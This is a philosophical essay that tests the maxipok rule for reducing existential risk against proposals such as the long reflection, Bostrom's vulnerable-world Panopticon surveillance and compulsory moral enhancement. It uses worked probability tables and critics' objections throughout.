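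Proposed lengths for the reflection range from centuries or more (Ord) to perhaps tens of thousands of years (the Global Priorities Institute's agenda) to perhaps a million (MacAskill). Security has to come first because risk accumulates over such long waits. In the example above, waiting beats locking in only if humanity has at least a 79% chance of surviving the wait. At a 5% risk per century, the chance of survival would be 81% after four centuries and 77% after five. A reflection of ten thousand years would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 0.23% per century, and one of a million years only if it were below roughly one in 43,000 per century.

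Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, attacked the whole proposal. The Forum's entry credits him and Felix Stocker with the objection that virtually eliminating existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about matters such as space colonization, global governance and cognitive enhancement. The reflection is supposed to come before those decisions. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* illustrates the problem with nuclear war, which he takes to be the best understood of the risks. Ending that risk would require radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, so humanity would have made one of its most important choices before it began to reflect.

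This objection seems right about the most ambitious version of the idea, but it doesn't show that all lock-ins are equally bad. Bostrom's example of a machine that only guarantees security suggests a compromise in which humanity locks in protection against catastrophe but leaves its other values open. If such a singleton were as safe as early lock-in and kept humanity's prospects as good as waiting would, it would be better than both.

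| Choice | Chance of surviving | Average value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock in mediocre values now | 99% | 0.60 | 0.594 |
| Wait without a singleton | 95% | 0.75 | 0.7125 |
| Lock in protection only, and choose values later | 99% | 0.75 | 0.7425 |

Maxipok rates the first and last rows equally, although the last is worth a quarter more. But a protective singleton could go beyond its job and become a tyranny that makes the future worthless. If the chance of this is above about 4%, waiting without a singleton is better. Caplan's estimate of 25% for a united world is far higher, though it covers regimes that eventually end. A machine with narrow goals might be a safer protector because it wouldn't have a politician's ambitions, but people would have to get those goals right the first time.

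A reflection could also fail by never ending. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a forum post, objects that the period would rule out some of the main ways societies compete and experiment. Proponents of the reflection would stop people from settling the stars, and they don't treat faster economic growth or higher fertility as signs of a better society. If the ban on expansion persisted out of habit, humanity might survive comfortably without reaching technological maturity, an outcome Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

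Postponing a few particular decisions takes much less control than pausing history as a whole. MacAskill suggests delaying widespread settlement of space and extraction of its resources, to keep options open. MacAskill and Assadi propose an explicit temporary ban on acquiring resources beyond Earth. They also suggest international agreements on AI regulation or limits on computing power, to give people more time to deliberate before AGI arrives. Where a lock-in can't be delayed, they want to improve it by spreading power over the institutions that govern AGI and by encouraging moral reflection beforehand, possibly with AI's help. Even a temporary ban needs someone to enforce it, so Hanson's objection still partly applies. But only a few countries and companies can launch anything into space or train the most powerful AI systems, and monitoring them is a much smaller task than governing everyone.

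## Universal surveillance and global policing

Far more people could gain access to other dangerous technologies than to rockets or the most powerful AI systems. If anyone with basic training in biology could build a weapon that killed millions, protecting humanity might mean watching everybody. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explores this possibility and describes a surveillance system that might cope with it. The system is a hard case for maxipok, since the rule seems to favour any amount of surveillance that makes existential catastrophe less likely.

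### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either invariably or by default. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

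Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes." The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that they had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that case, Szilard couldn't have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the United States had closed its physics departments, the expelled researchers would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery anyway.

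After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, enforcing the ban with paid informants, police raids and executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can still assemble a bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this example. It holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." He means a world with three features:

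- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual."

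Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of population is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. This is still well short of existential catastrophe, which Bostrom covers in a separate version of the hypothesis called x-VWH. He chose the lower threshold to find when the dangers of the present world order would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change, and people who dislike surveillance might well accept it to prevent the destruction of whole regions.

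He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause it | Easy nukes | Policing that stops attacks in advance |
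| 2a | Powerful actors gain both the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to do it | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first is safe | Strong global governance |
| 2b | A great many people each profit from a slightly damaging act | Global warming several times worse than the real thing | Global governance, usually without intensive surveillance |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people go ahead with it | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | More caution by whoever gets there first |

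In a Type 1 vulnerability, the easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to devastate civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen in a year that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years, because one success anywhere would be enough.

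He considers restricting technology in general and changing what people want, and concludes that each offers at most partial protection. That leaves policing within states and governance between them. He thinks that with both, the world could contain most vulnerabilities and safely continue scientific development.

Surveillance of ordinary citizens is central only to preventing Type 1 catastrophes. It would do little about a nuclear standoff, and Bostrom acknowledges that it could make one worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and persuade its people.

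### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station," where a "freedom officer" watches it and can question the wearer over an audio link or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that already have enough sensors.

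The system has some protections. It blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation, and both software and human overseers monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways people could use such a system.

Bostrom suggests the Panopticon may soon be affordable. He says that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP, though he doesn't claim that anyone can provide it at that price yet. His estimate was slightly optimistic in 2019. With 7.7 billion people and world output of about $88 trillion at market exchange rates, the cost would have been about 1.2% of GDP, falling below 1% only after an adjustment for lower prices in poorer countries. With about 8.3 billion people and output of roughly $120 trillion, it would now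 be about $1.16 trillion, or just under 1%. Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

Bostrom writes that if one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to fail to set up the machinery for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens, or some other almost perfectly reliable safeguard. A state that refused because it valued personal freedom too highly, or because its constitution protected privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community." Even if its government were admirable in other ways, he compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

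This is a serious argument if the danger is real, because the refusing state would be imposing an enormous risk on people who had no say. But it is hard to establish that the danger is real. Bostrom notes elsewhere in the paper that governments may be unable to explain a vulnerability publicly without helping somebody exploit it. A free country might therefore have to give up its citizens' privacy on evidence they couldn't examine, presented by governments that would gain power if the citizens accepted it.

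### What Bostrom does and doesn't claim

Bostrom concludes that these considerations give a "pro tanto" reason, one that other reasons may outweigh, to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. The likelier the hypothesis is, the more weight he gives this reason, more or less in proportion. He says the paper does not judge the overall balance of reasons.

He lists several costs. Despots could use better methods of social control to prevent rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and anonymity would no longer protect people with unpopular beliefs. If people thought everything they said was on the record, they might become guarded and bland. A world government would carry the dangers of a bad singleton, and it could also be rigid, remote from the people it governed and lacking in legitimacy. He also mentions possible benefits,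 namely less crime, milder punishments, more trust between strangers and fewer wars.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay that opposes the Panopticon, treats it as Bostrom's plan. One reader objected in the comments that Bostrom only analyses such measures and doesn't advocate them. The essayist replied that, according to the policy implications listed at the start of Bostrom's paper, civilization would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that democratize mass destruction.

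The commenter seems to be right about the text. That sentence describes what a general capacity would require and leaves open whether the capacity is worth having. But a strict follower of maxipok can't appeal to Bostrom's reasons for caution, because blandness, lost privacy and fear of the authorities don't count unless they affect existential risk. Only other existential risks could then count against Bostrom's qualified reason in favour of the capacity.

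### Building the system in advance

Bostrom doubts there would be time to set up global surveillance after a specific danger appears. Although the superpowers lived in fear of nuclear annihilation during the Cold War and spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, several decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take many years to build, and there might be much less warning than that. A biology lab could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. In an unfavourable case, he says, the lead time could be hours or days.

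Bostrom therefore suggests that societies could develop the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance without coming close to using it fully. He admits this would make oppression more likely. He quotes a warning from Sanchez (2013) about cameras that the state installs in every home but switches on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rules for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would be available to anyone who later came to power with worse intentions. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and says that building it creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way.

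His proposed safeguard is "structured transparency," under which the system would need permission from several independent parties before it could operate. Decision-makers would see only the information they legitimately needed, with names and other details removed where possible. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and somewhat resists abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. In a note, he adds that people could subvert a well-meant project while implementing it, that design flaws might show up only after a period of normal use, and that even a sound system could inspire imitations without its protections.

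Shared control also conflicts with the need for speed. Suppose five parties hold keys, and each has a 5% chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing in an emergency. If all five must agree, the system fails to start about 23% of the time. If any three are enough, it fails only about 0.1% of the time, but a would-be dictator then needs to capture only three. If the dictator has an independent 10% chance of capturing each party, the chance of capturing at least three is about 0.9%, compared with 0.001% for all five. Real captures wouldn't be independent, because someone strong enough to control three key-holders can probably reach the others.

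Bostrom also argues for starting early because a careful project in calm times might pre-empt a hastier and less well-intentioned one during a crisis, and so reduce the risk of totalitarianism. This is plausible only if governments would otherwise build the worse system.

The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, would be extremely hesitant to live under the Panopticon and suspects there are other ways out. But he asks whether a surveillance system could be designed to enhance liberty. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance," meaning surveillance with very strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where possible. He observes that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to do individuals little harm. He also thinks surveillance could be much improved, because most surveillance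 agencies have had little outside oversight and no effective competition.

The comparison with Apple is only moderately reassuring. As Nielsen says, Apple has no power of life and death over him, and he could buy a different phone. A worldwide monitoring system would have police to enforce it, and nobody could leave it.

### False alarms and missed plotters

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000. Suppose the Panopticon screens everyone once, identifies all 8,000, and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everybody else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, and only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a real danger.

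How bad this is depends on what happens after a flag. If an officer watches each feed for five minutes and moves on, clearing 8 million feeds takes about 670,000 hours, a feasible one-day job for about 83,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. But the tags would run all the time, and if the AI made this many mistakes every day, the average person would be reviewed about once every three years. Bostrom mentions a version in which a hundred random citizens watch each anonymized clip, and the authorities receive it if at least ten think it deserves investigation. At 8 million clips a day, each person on Earth would have to watch one about every ten days.

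Arrests are a much bigger problem than reviews. If the police detained everyone the AI flagged, they would lock up a thousand innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01% or less, unless human reviewers first cleared most of the people flagged.

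Engineers could reduce false alarms by raising the AI's threshold for flagging people, but it would then miss more plotters. With easy nukes, a system that caught 99% of 8,000 plotters would miss 80, who might destroy 80 cities. Civilization could plausibly survive that, but one missed plotter with a pathogen that could kill billions might be enough to end it. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 8,000, the system could miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000.

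This overstates the danger, since most members of the residual would presumably never make a serious attempt. But if only 80 did, the acceptable miss rate would be about one in 8,000. If the pathogen took a team a year to make, that would help, because the system would have many chances to detect the work.

The Panopticon is likely to be most reliable against attacks that each do limited damage, and least reliable against a single release that could end civilization. This is a problem for justifying it by maxipok, which gives the highest priority to preventing that kind of release.

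### Whether the world is vulnerable

The case for universal surveillance depends on how probable a black ball is, and nobody has a good way to measure this. Hanson was sceptical in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writing that he had yet to see data showing that guns, germs, computer hacking and the like are letting smaller groups do more and more damage, though people often warn of this. He cited Kevin Kelly's claim that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg's finding of no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Sandberg put the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons about level on one index of lethality per dollar, and the heavier weapons also need large support teams.

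The lack of a trend counts against the claim that the danger from small groups is already rising steadily. It is weaker evidence against the vulnerable world hypothesis, because a single invention could suddenly increase the danger. In Bostrom's example of easy nukes, no one could have predicted the threat from a record of small-group violence up to 1933.

Nielsen makes roughly this point using real nuclear weapons as an example. He thinks bringing together two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry, would seem an absurd way to destroy a city to anyone who didn't already know a great deal of physics. He also calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy isn't what makes bombs expensive. He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin," meaning procedures that are simple, easy to carry out, immensely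 destructive and nearly impossible to govern. He contrasts the vulnerable world with a "Friendly World," in which it is extremely unlikely that any such capability will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume the friendly version without arguing for it.

Hanson also objects that extreme cases are a poor basis for policy. Unlikely disasters that more governance would prevent have to be weighed against unlikely disasters it would cause, and he thinks this may be very hard to do. He complains that Bostrom looked harder for new advantages of strong governance than for new disadvantages. Bostrom's defence is that the disadvantages are already well known. That may be true of the familiar ones, but a system that records everybody's hand movements could fail in ways that no earlier government has.

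### Narrower controls

Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, laboratories could run background checks on staff who work with dangerous organisms and monitor them more closely. Governments could require licences for amateur genetic engineering, and suppliers could check who their customers are. A few closely monitored companies could sell synthetic DNA as a service, so people wouldn't need to own synthesis machines.

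Such controls make false alarms more manageable. If they covered a million people with access to the relevant tools, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag a thousand innocent people, few enough for investigators to look into each case properly. The ratio of innocents to plotters among those flagged would improve only if plotters were more common among people who seek access, which seems likely. People outside the field would not have to wear monitoring devices.

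In 2019, Bostrom pointed out two weaknesses in the existing rules. They were not coordinated globally, so someone with bad intentions could look for a country with laxer ones. They also focused on physical samples of dangerous organisms, although information and technology were increasingly the main concern.

Screening of synthetic DNA has since advanced unevenly. Under a 2024 US federal framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. In May 2025, shortly after that requirement was due to take effect, an executive order directed officials to revise or replace the framework within ninety days. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan kept the basic aim, calling for institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen.

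The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks Bostrom relies too heavily on the metaphor of drawing inventions from an urn. If inventions come out at random, all we can do is react to them. Ćirković would rather build a map of possible technologies beforehand, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, to show which ones depend on which and where the dangerous ones lie. He compares this to how a good car mechanic finds a fault by knowing roughly how the groups of parts fit together, without memorizing every part. Researchers already use partial methods of this kind, such as patent analysis and expert surveys, to forecast particular technologies.

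With a good map of dangerous technologies, governments would know what to monitor, which could make universal monitoring unnecessary. Terrorists could also use the map to find those technologies. Ćirković recognizes that critics may think the problem is too complex, and replies that people have often wrongly called things impossible. This is fair, but a map that missed only one black ball in a hundred might still miss the one that caused a catastrophe.

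*enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that very good vaccines, better protective equipment or a stronger immune system would also contain engineered pandemics, without any surveillance. A commenter on the essay replied that Bostrom's definition of a Type 1 black ball already assumes such protection isn't enough. This is correct, but it means that identifying a black ball requires knowing what defences will be available as well as how deadly the weapon is.

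Bostrom warns that narrow controls would work in only some scenarios, and perhaps only temporarily. If a black ball used materials as common as glass and batteries, there would be no suppliers to regulate.

### When maxipok rejects the Panopticon

Maxipok favours the Panopticon only if it removes more existential risk than it adds. The main risk it adds is permanent tyranny. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) notes that a stable regime built on AI surveillance would also qualify as a catastrophe under Ord's definition, and cites Feldstein's observation that even democracies with strong legal traditions often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes.

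Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a Type 1 black ball appears this century, and that the Panopticon would stop 80% of the existential catastrophes the ball would otherwise cause. Suppose also that the Panopticon adds a 1% chance of a permanent and ruinous tyranny, the figure derived earlier from Caplan's estimate for a united world.

| Danger | Chance that the black ball ends in existential catastrophe | Risk without the system | Risk removed | Risk added | Maxipok's verdict |
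|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | 2% | 0.4% | 0.32% | 1% | Reject |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 6% | 4.8% | 1% | Accept |
| Engineered pandemic, if narrower controls already prevent three quarters of the risk | 7.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1% | Accept, barely |

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, maxipok would imply rejecting the Panopticon even though the bombs might kill a billion people, because humanity would probably recover. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today might reasonably accept the Panopticon. Maxipok therefore permits less surveillance here than ordinary concern for human life might, although people usually worry that it would demand too much.

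*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that the Panopticon would add much more existential risk than its supporters suppose, so it fails even if existential risk is all that matters. A global surveillance state would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it reason to crush dissent, blame scapegoats and suppress even harmless innovations that might create rivals. It would also want powerful AI and nuclear weapons for itself. And it might not solve the world's problems even if it could, just as many governments today subsidize fossil fuels.

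The essay supports this with examples of state killing, including the Mongol conquests, the Thirty Years War and the Khmer Rouge. These are good evidence that a surveillance state could devastate its own people, but weaker evidence about existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered each time. The arguments about stagnation and weapons are stronger on this point, since the Panopticon would have to keep both under control for as long as it lasted. If either raised the added risk from 1% to 2%, the last row of the table would change to a rejection, and at 5% all three rows would.

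Surveillance might also enlarge the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the people who would destroy civilization. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after her sufferings in the Cultural Revolution. He fears a vicious circle in which more policing creates more enemies of civilization, which in turn creates a need for more policing. Because the example is fictional, it can't show how large the effect is. If the Panopticon stopped 99% of attacks, the number of attackers would have to grow a hundredfold for as many attacks to succeed as would without it. If it stopped only half, the number would only have to double, so the effect matters most for a system that is oppressive but fails to stop many attacks.

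The engineered pandemic is a better test of maxipok because the Panopticon does reduce existential risk there. In the second row, it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 94% to 97.8%. But if constant observation made the future permanently worse by more than about 3.9%, the expected value would be lower with the system than without it. In the last row, where narrower controls are already in place, a permanent loss of about 0.2% would be enough. If people became cautious and conventional, as Bostrom fears, the loss might well be larger than that. It would be hard to call such a future dismal, so maxipok would count it as OK and recommend the tags.

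A defender of the Panopticon could say that it needn't be permanent. One commenter on the essay suggested that unusually strong surveillance of particular activities might be best for a limited period, if humanity is in a time of perils. Most of the loss would then disappear, as it would with a temporary world government. But Bostrom's argument doesn't establish when the tags could come off. They protect people from inventions that nobody has foreseen, and those who run the system could always say that the next invention might destroy civilization.

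## Compulsory moral enhancement

Moral enhancement would change people's wishes, whereas the Panopticon would catch those who act on the worst of them. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that humanity has become so destructive that we should look for ways to make people morally better, using drugs or genetic changes if education isn't enough. In 2008 they added that any safe and effective method should be compulsory. If such a method made extinction less likely, maxipok would seem to favour imposing it on billions of people who might not want it.

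### The argument from destructive power

John Harris, one of their most persistent critics, sets out the five claims of the 2008 paper. In condensed form, as Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, gives them, they are:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people, and drugs or genes that made us cleverer would speed this up.
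3. In a huge population, some people will want to cause such harm unless moral enhancement is very widespread.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale isn't possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. So until it is, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, trace the problem to evolution. Humans spent nearly all their history in small groups whose tools affected only their immediate surroundings, and their morality suits those conditions. They care strongly about insiders and much less about anyone else. In the mid-twentieth century, a few states gained the power to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect many more people, perhaps millions, to gain it this century.

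Harris rejects the first claim. A gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people within minutes in 2007, but a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 probably saved 290. Persson and Savulescu reply that such opportunities are rare, whereas almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd. They also point out that life depends on many conditions holding at once, so removing any one of them can end it. Stopping one attack doesn't protect humanity from later ones, whereas destroying humanity is irreversible. This last point seems right, and it is the one that matters for maxipok.

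Their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) widens the argument. According to Andersson's *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To* (2014), the threats it lists include global warming, famine, terrorism and even liberal democracy. The book also questions whether people have a right to privacy. If they don't, there is one less objection to closer surveillance in liberal societies. As Andersson's title suggests, the moral failings that enhancement is meant to fix are also an obstacle to it. Voters who are too selfish to cut emissions are unlikely to vote for a treatment that would make them less selfish, and a government that imposed it anyway would itself be made up of untreated people.

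### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagine a computer that monitors every human mind and can alter it within nanoseconds without the person noticing. The machine intervenes only when someone is about to commit murder, torture, rape or something equally grave, and then makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It allows lesser wrongs, such as cheating on taxes.

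In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend the God Machine with a case adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You think it over and choose the right act for good reasons, so the mechanism never switches on. You seem to deserve as much praise as someone without the mechanism, because it played no part in your decision. Similarly, they say, someone who chooses to stay in a room stays freely even if, unknown to them, the door is locked. If this is correct, the machine wouldn't affect the freedom of people who never come close to murder.

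They concede that the machine goes further than the law, which people can break at the risk of punishment. But they think the freedom to commit atrocities is worth very little compared with the harm to victims. They don't expect anyone to build the machine. They also don't count it as moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives. They use the thought experiment to test whether our horror at the idea has a rational basis.

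Harris asked who would regulate the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review borderline cases, but that some prohibitions, such as the one on killing innocent people without their consent, should be irrevocable. If members of the assembly were about to repeal one of these, the machine would intervene in their minds to stop them, so the prohibition would be locked in. This is also a problem for anyone who wants the machine to help humanity survive, because it would stop a government from killing an innocent person even if nothing else could prevent extinction.

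### The freedom to do wrong

Harris takes his main objection from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God describes humankind as "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris holds that goodness has to be chosen, which is impossible if people have no alternative. He says he wouldn't wish to sacrifice freedom for survival, though he admits he might lack the courage when the time came.

This directly rejects maxipok, but it is easier to accept for one's own life than for everyone's. A society that refuses enhancement also risks the lives of members who would rather be safe, and extinction would end everyone's freedom. Pugh (2017) notes in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that critics who appeal to the freedom to fall still have to explain why that freedom is worth more than the good conduct they would give up for it.

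Persson and Savulescu also deny that enhancement would reduce freedom at all. If people can be free even though earlier causes fix everything they do, enhancement only causes them to do what they think good more often, as the most virtuous people already do. If freedom instead requires earlier causes to leave our choices open, enhancement can't be fully effective, because our freedom limits it.

A treatment that leaves everyone able to choose mass murder can't guarantee that nobody will. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) complains that Persson and Savulescu first demanded enhancement strong enough to ensure that catastrophe wouldn't happen, and later wrote mostly about improving motivation. Their argument about survival requires a treatment nearly as reliable as the God Machine, but their argument about freedom works best for one that some people could resist.

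The first possibility has a different problem, because fanatics also do what they think is good. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, the philosopher Tom Douglas argues that some interventions needn't restrict anyone's freedom to be immoral, such as those that reduce emotional biases or the temptation to act against one's sincere judgement. This is a good defence of treatment for people who want to behave better. But someone who sincerely believes humanity should die out would become more dangerous if he acted on his judgements more consistently.

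Harris adds that people can lose a freedom without noticing. If an official secretly cancels your passport, you are no longer free to travel, even if you never try. Robert Sparrow makes a related point in *Better living through chemistry*, using Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination: a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will. On this view, people under the God Machine would be unfree even if it never intervened. Sparrow also thinks that people are much more likely to misuse any technology for shaping dispositions than to use it for good. This seems a better objection than Milton's, because it doesn't assume that the ability to commit murder has any value.

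### How much danger it would remove

The case for accepting these losses depends on how much safer compulsory enhancement would make humanity, and Bostrom gives reason to think the gain would be small. He thinks halving the apocalyptic residual, his term for would-be destroyers of civilization, might cut the risk from easily made weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10%.

Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. Nobody knows how destructive it would be. Bostrom thinks the figure may be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization might therefore be one, a few dozen or many thousands. Halving the residual, the group of people who would carry out such an attack, prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the group's new size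 and its old one.

Suppose the number of people needed is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to some large figure. If the residual has *R* members, all of whom act, the chance that this is enough is proportional to log *R*. Halving the residual then reduces the risk by a fraction log 2 / log *R*, which is 0.301/3.903, or about 8%, for the 8,000 members assumed for the Panopticon. Bostrom's range of 5 to 10% corresponds to a residual of about a million people at the low end and about a thousand at the high end.

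| Share of the residual that treatment reforms | People remaining | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 800 | 26% |
| 99% | 80 | 51% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 77% |

The treatment would have to work on nearly every fanatic in the world, and fanatics would probably try hardest to avoid it. Harris makes a similar criticism without the numbers. He says that if one malicious person can destroy everyone, it is odd to rely on a treatment that merely reduces malevolence. He adds that negligence and stupidity may be just as dangerous. Persson and Savulescu agree about negligence and reply that they only claimed moral enhancement was necessary.

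In the earlier example of an engineered pandemic, the risk of existential catastrophe was 6%. Halving the residual would cut this by a little under half a percentage point. Maxipok would favour treating eight billion people for that reduction, provided the treatment added less risk than it removed. But the treatment would lower expected value if it made the future permanently worse by more than about 0.5%. It could also fail by maxipok's standard, since Caplan thought that drugs to make people docile would help a totalitarian regime survive. If the drugs raised the chance of permanent tyranny by half a percentage point, they would cancel the gain.

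Changing motives could help more when only a few people hold dangerous power. Bostrom points out that a new technology might at first be usable only by specialists in a certain kind of laboratory, so screening job applicants more closely could reduce the risk for several years. A nuclear standoff would also be much less alarming if the rival states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Neither closer screening nor friendlier relations between states would require treating the whole population.

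Universal enhancement looks more relevant to problems like climate change, in which many people each gain a little by doing damage, but Bostrom is doubtful even here. Suppose half the population would do something destructive to save 1% of their income, and enhancement raised that threshold to 2%. Enhancement would then prevent disaster only if the actual saving were between 1% and 2%.

### Whether anything improves moral conduct

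Persson and Savulescu admit that biomedical techniques are not imminent and may take too long to discover. The evidence they reviewed in 2012 comes largely from laboratory games played for money.

In one game, an investor chooses how much to hand to a partner, who receives three times that amount and may return some of it. Investors who inhaled the hormone oxytocin handed over considerably more than those who inhaled a placebo. In other experiments, people who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice a person of another race than one of their own race to save a group. They also cooperated less with outsiders when doing so benefited their own side. Persson and Savulescu want nearly the opposite, since they blame our troubles on sympathies that are too narrow. The original effect may also not be real. When Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the investment game in 2020 with several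 hundred people, oxytocin did not increase trust under conditions like those of the first experiment.

Studies of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, gave mixed results. People who took the antidepressant citalopram shared money more fairly when the decision was entirely theirs. But people rejected more unfair offers when researchers lowered their serotonin, which suggests that raising it might make people easier to exploit. In Savulescu and Persson's own research, propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure, reduced unconscious racial bias but also weakened utilitarian judgement, the tendency to favour whatever produces the most good overall. A supporter of maxipok might not consider weaker utilitarian judgement an improvement.

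Evidence about conduct outside the laboratory is better for people with particular disorders. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues followed more than 25,000 Swedish patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and reported in 2012 that men's rate of criminal convictions was about a third lower while they were taking medication. Persson and Savulescu give the example of hormone treatment that reduces the sex drive of paedophiles. In both cases, doctors know whom to treat and which impulse to weaken, but they know neither of these things about people who might want to end civilization.

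Testing whether a universal treatment works on that group would be nearly impossible. If one person in a million belongs to it, a trial would need more than 40 million people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that the treatment had halved the group's size. Researchers would also need a perfect way to identify its members.

Conduct seems to have improved greatly without biomedical help. Persson and Savulescu cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that two billion people would have died in the wars of the twentieth century, instead of 100 million, if those wars had killed as large a share of the population as wars in a typical tribal society. They respond that weapons have since become more powerful, so a single outbreak of violence could now end all life on Earth. Harris thinks education, law and public disapproval are still the best available ways to improve conduct,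 and on present evidence he is probably right.

### Enhancing people without telling them

A compulsory programme would meet resistance. The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be covert. He treats it as a public health measure and thinks a secret programme would promote liberty, equality, autonomy and welfare better than an open one. There is some sense in this, because an open programme has to threaten or punish people who refuse, while a secret one lets them get on with their lives.

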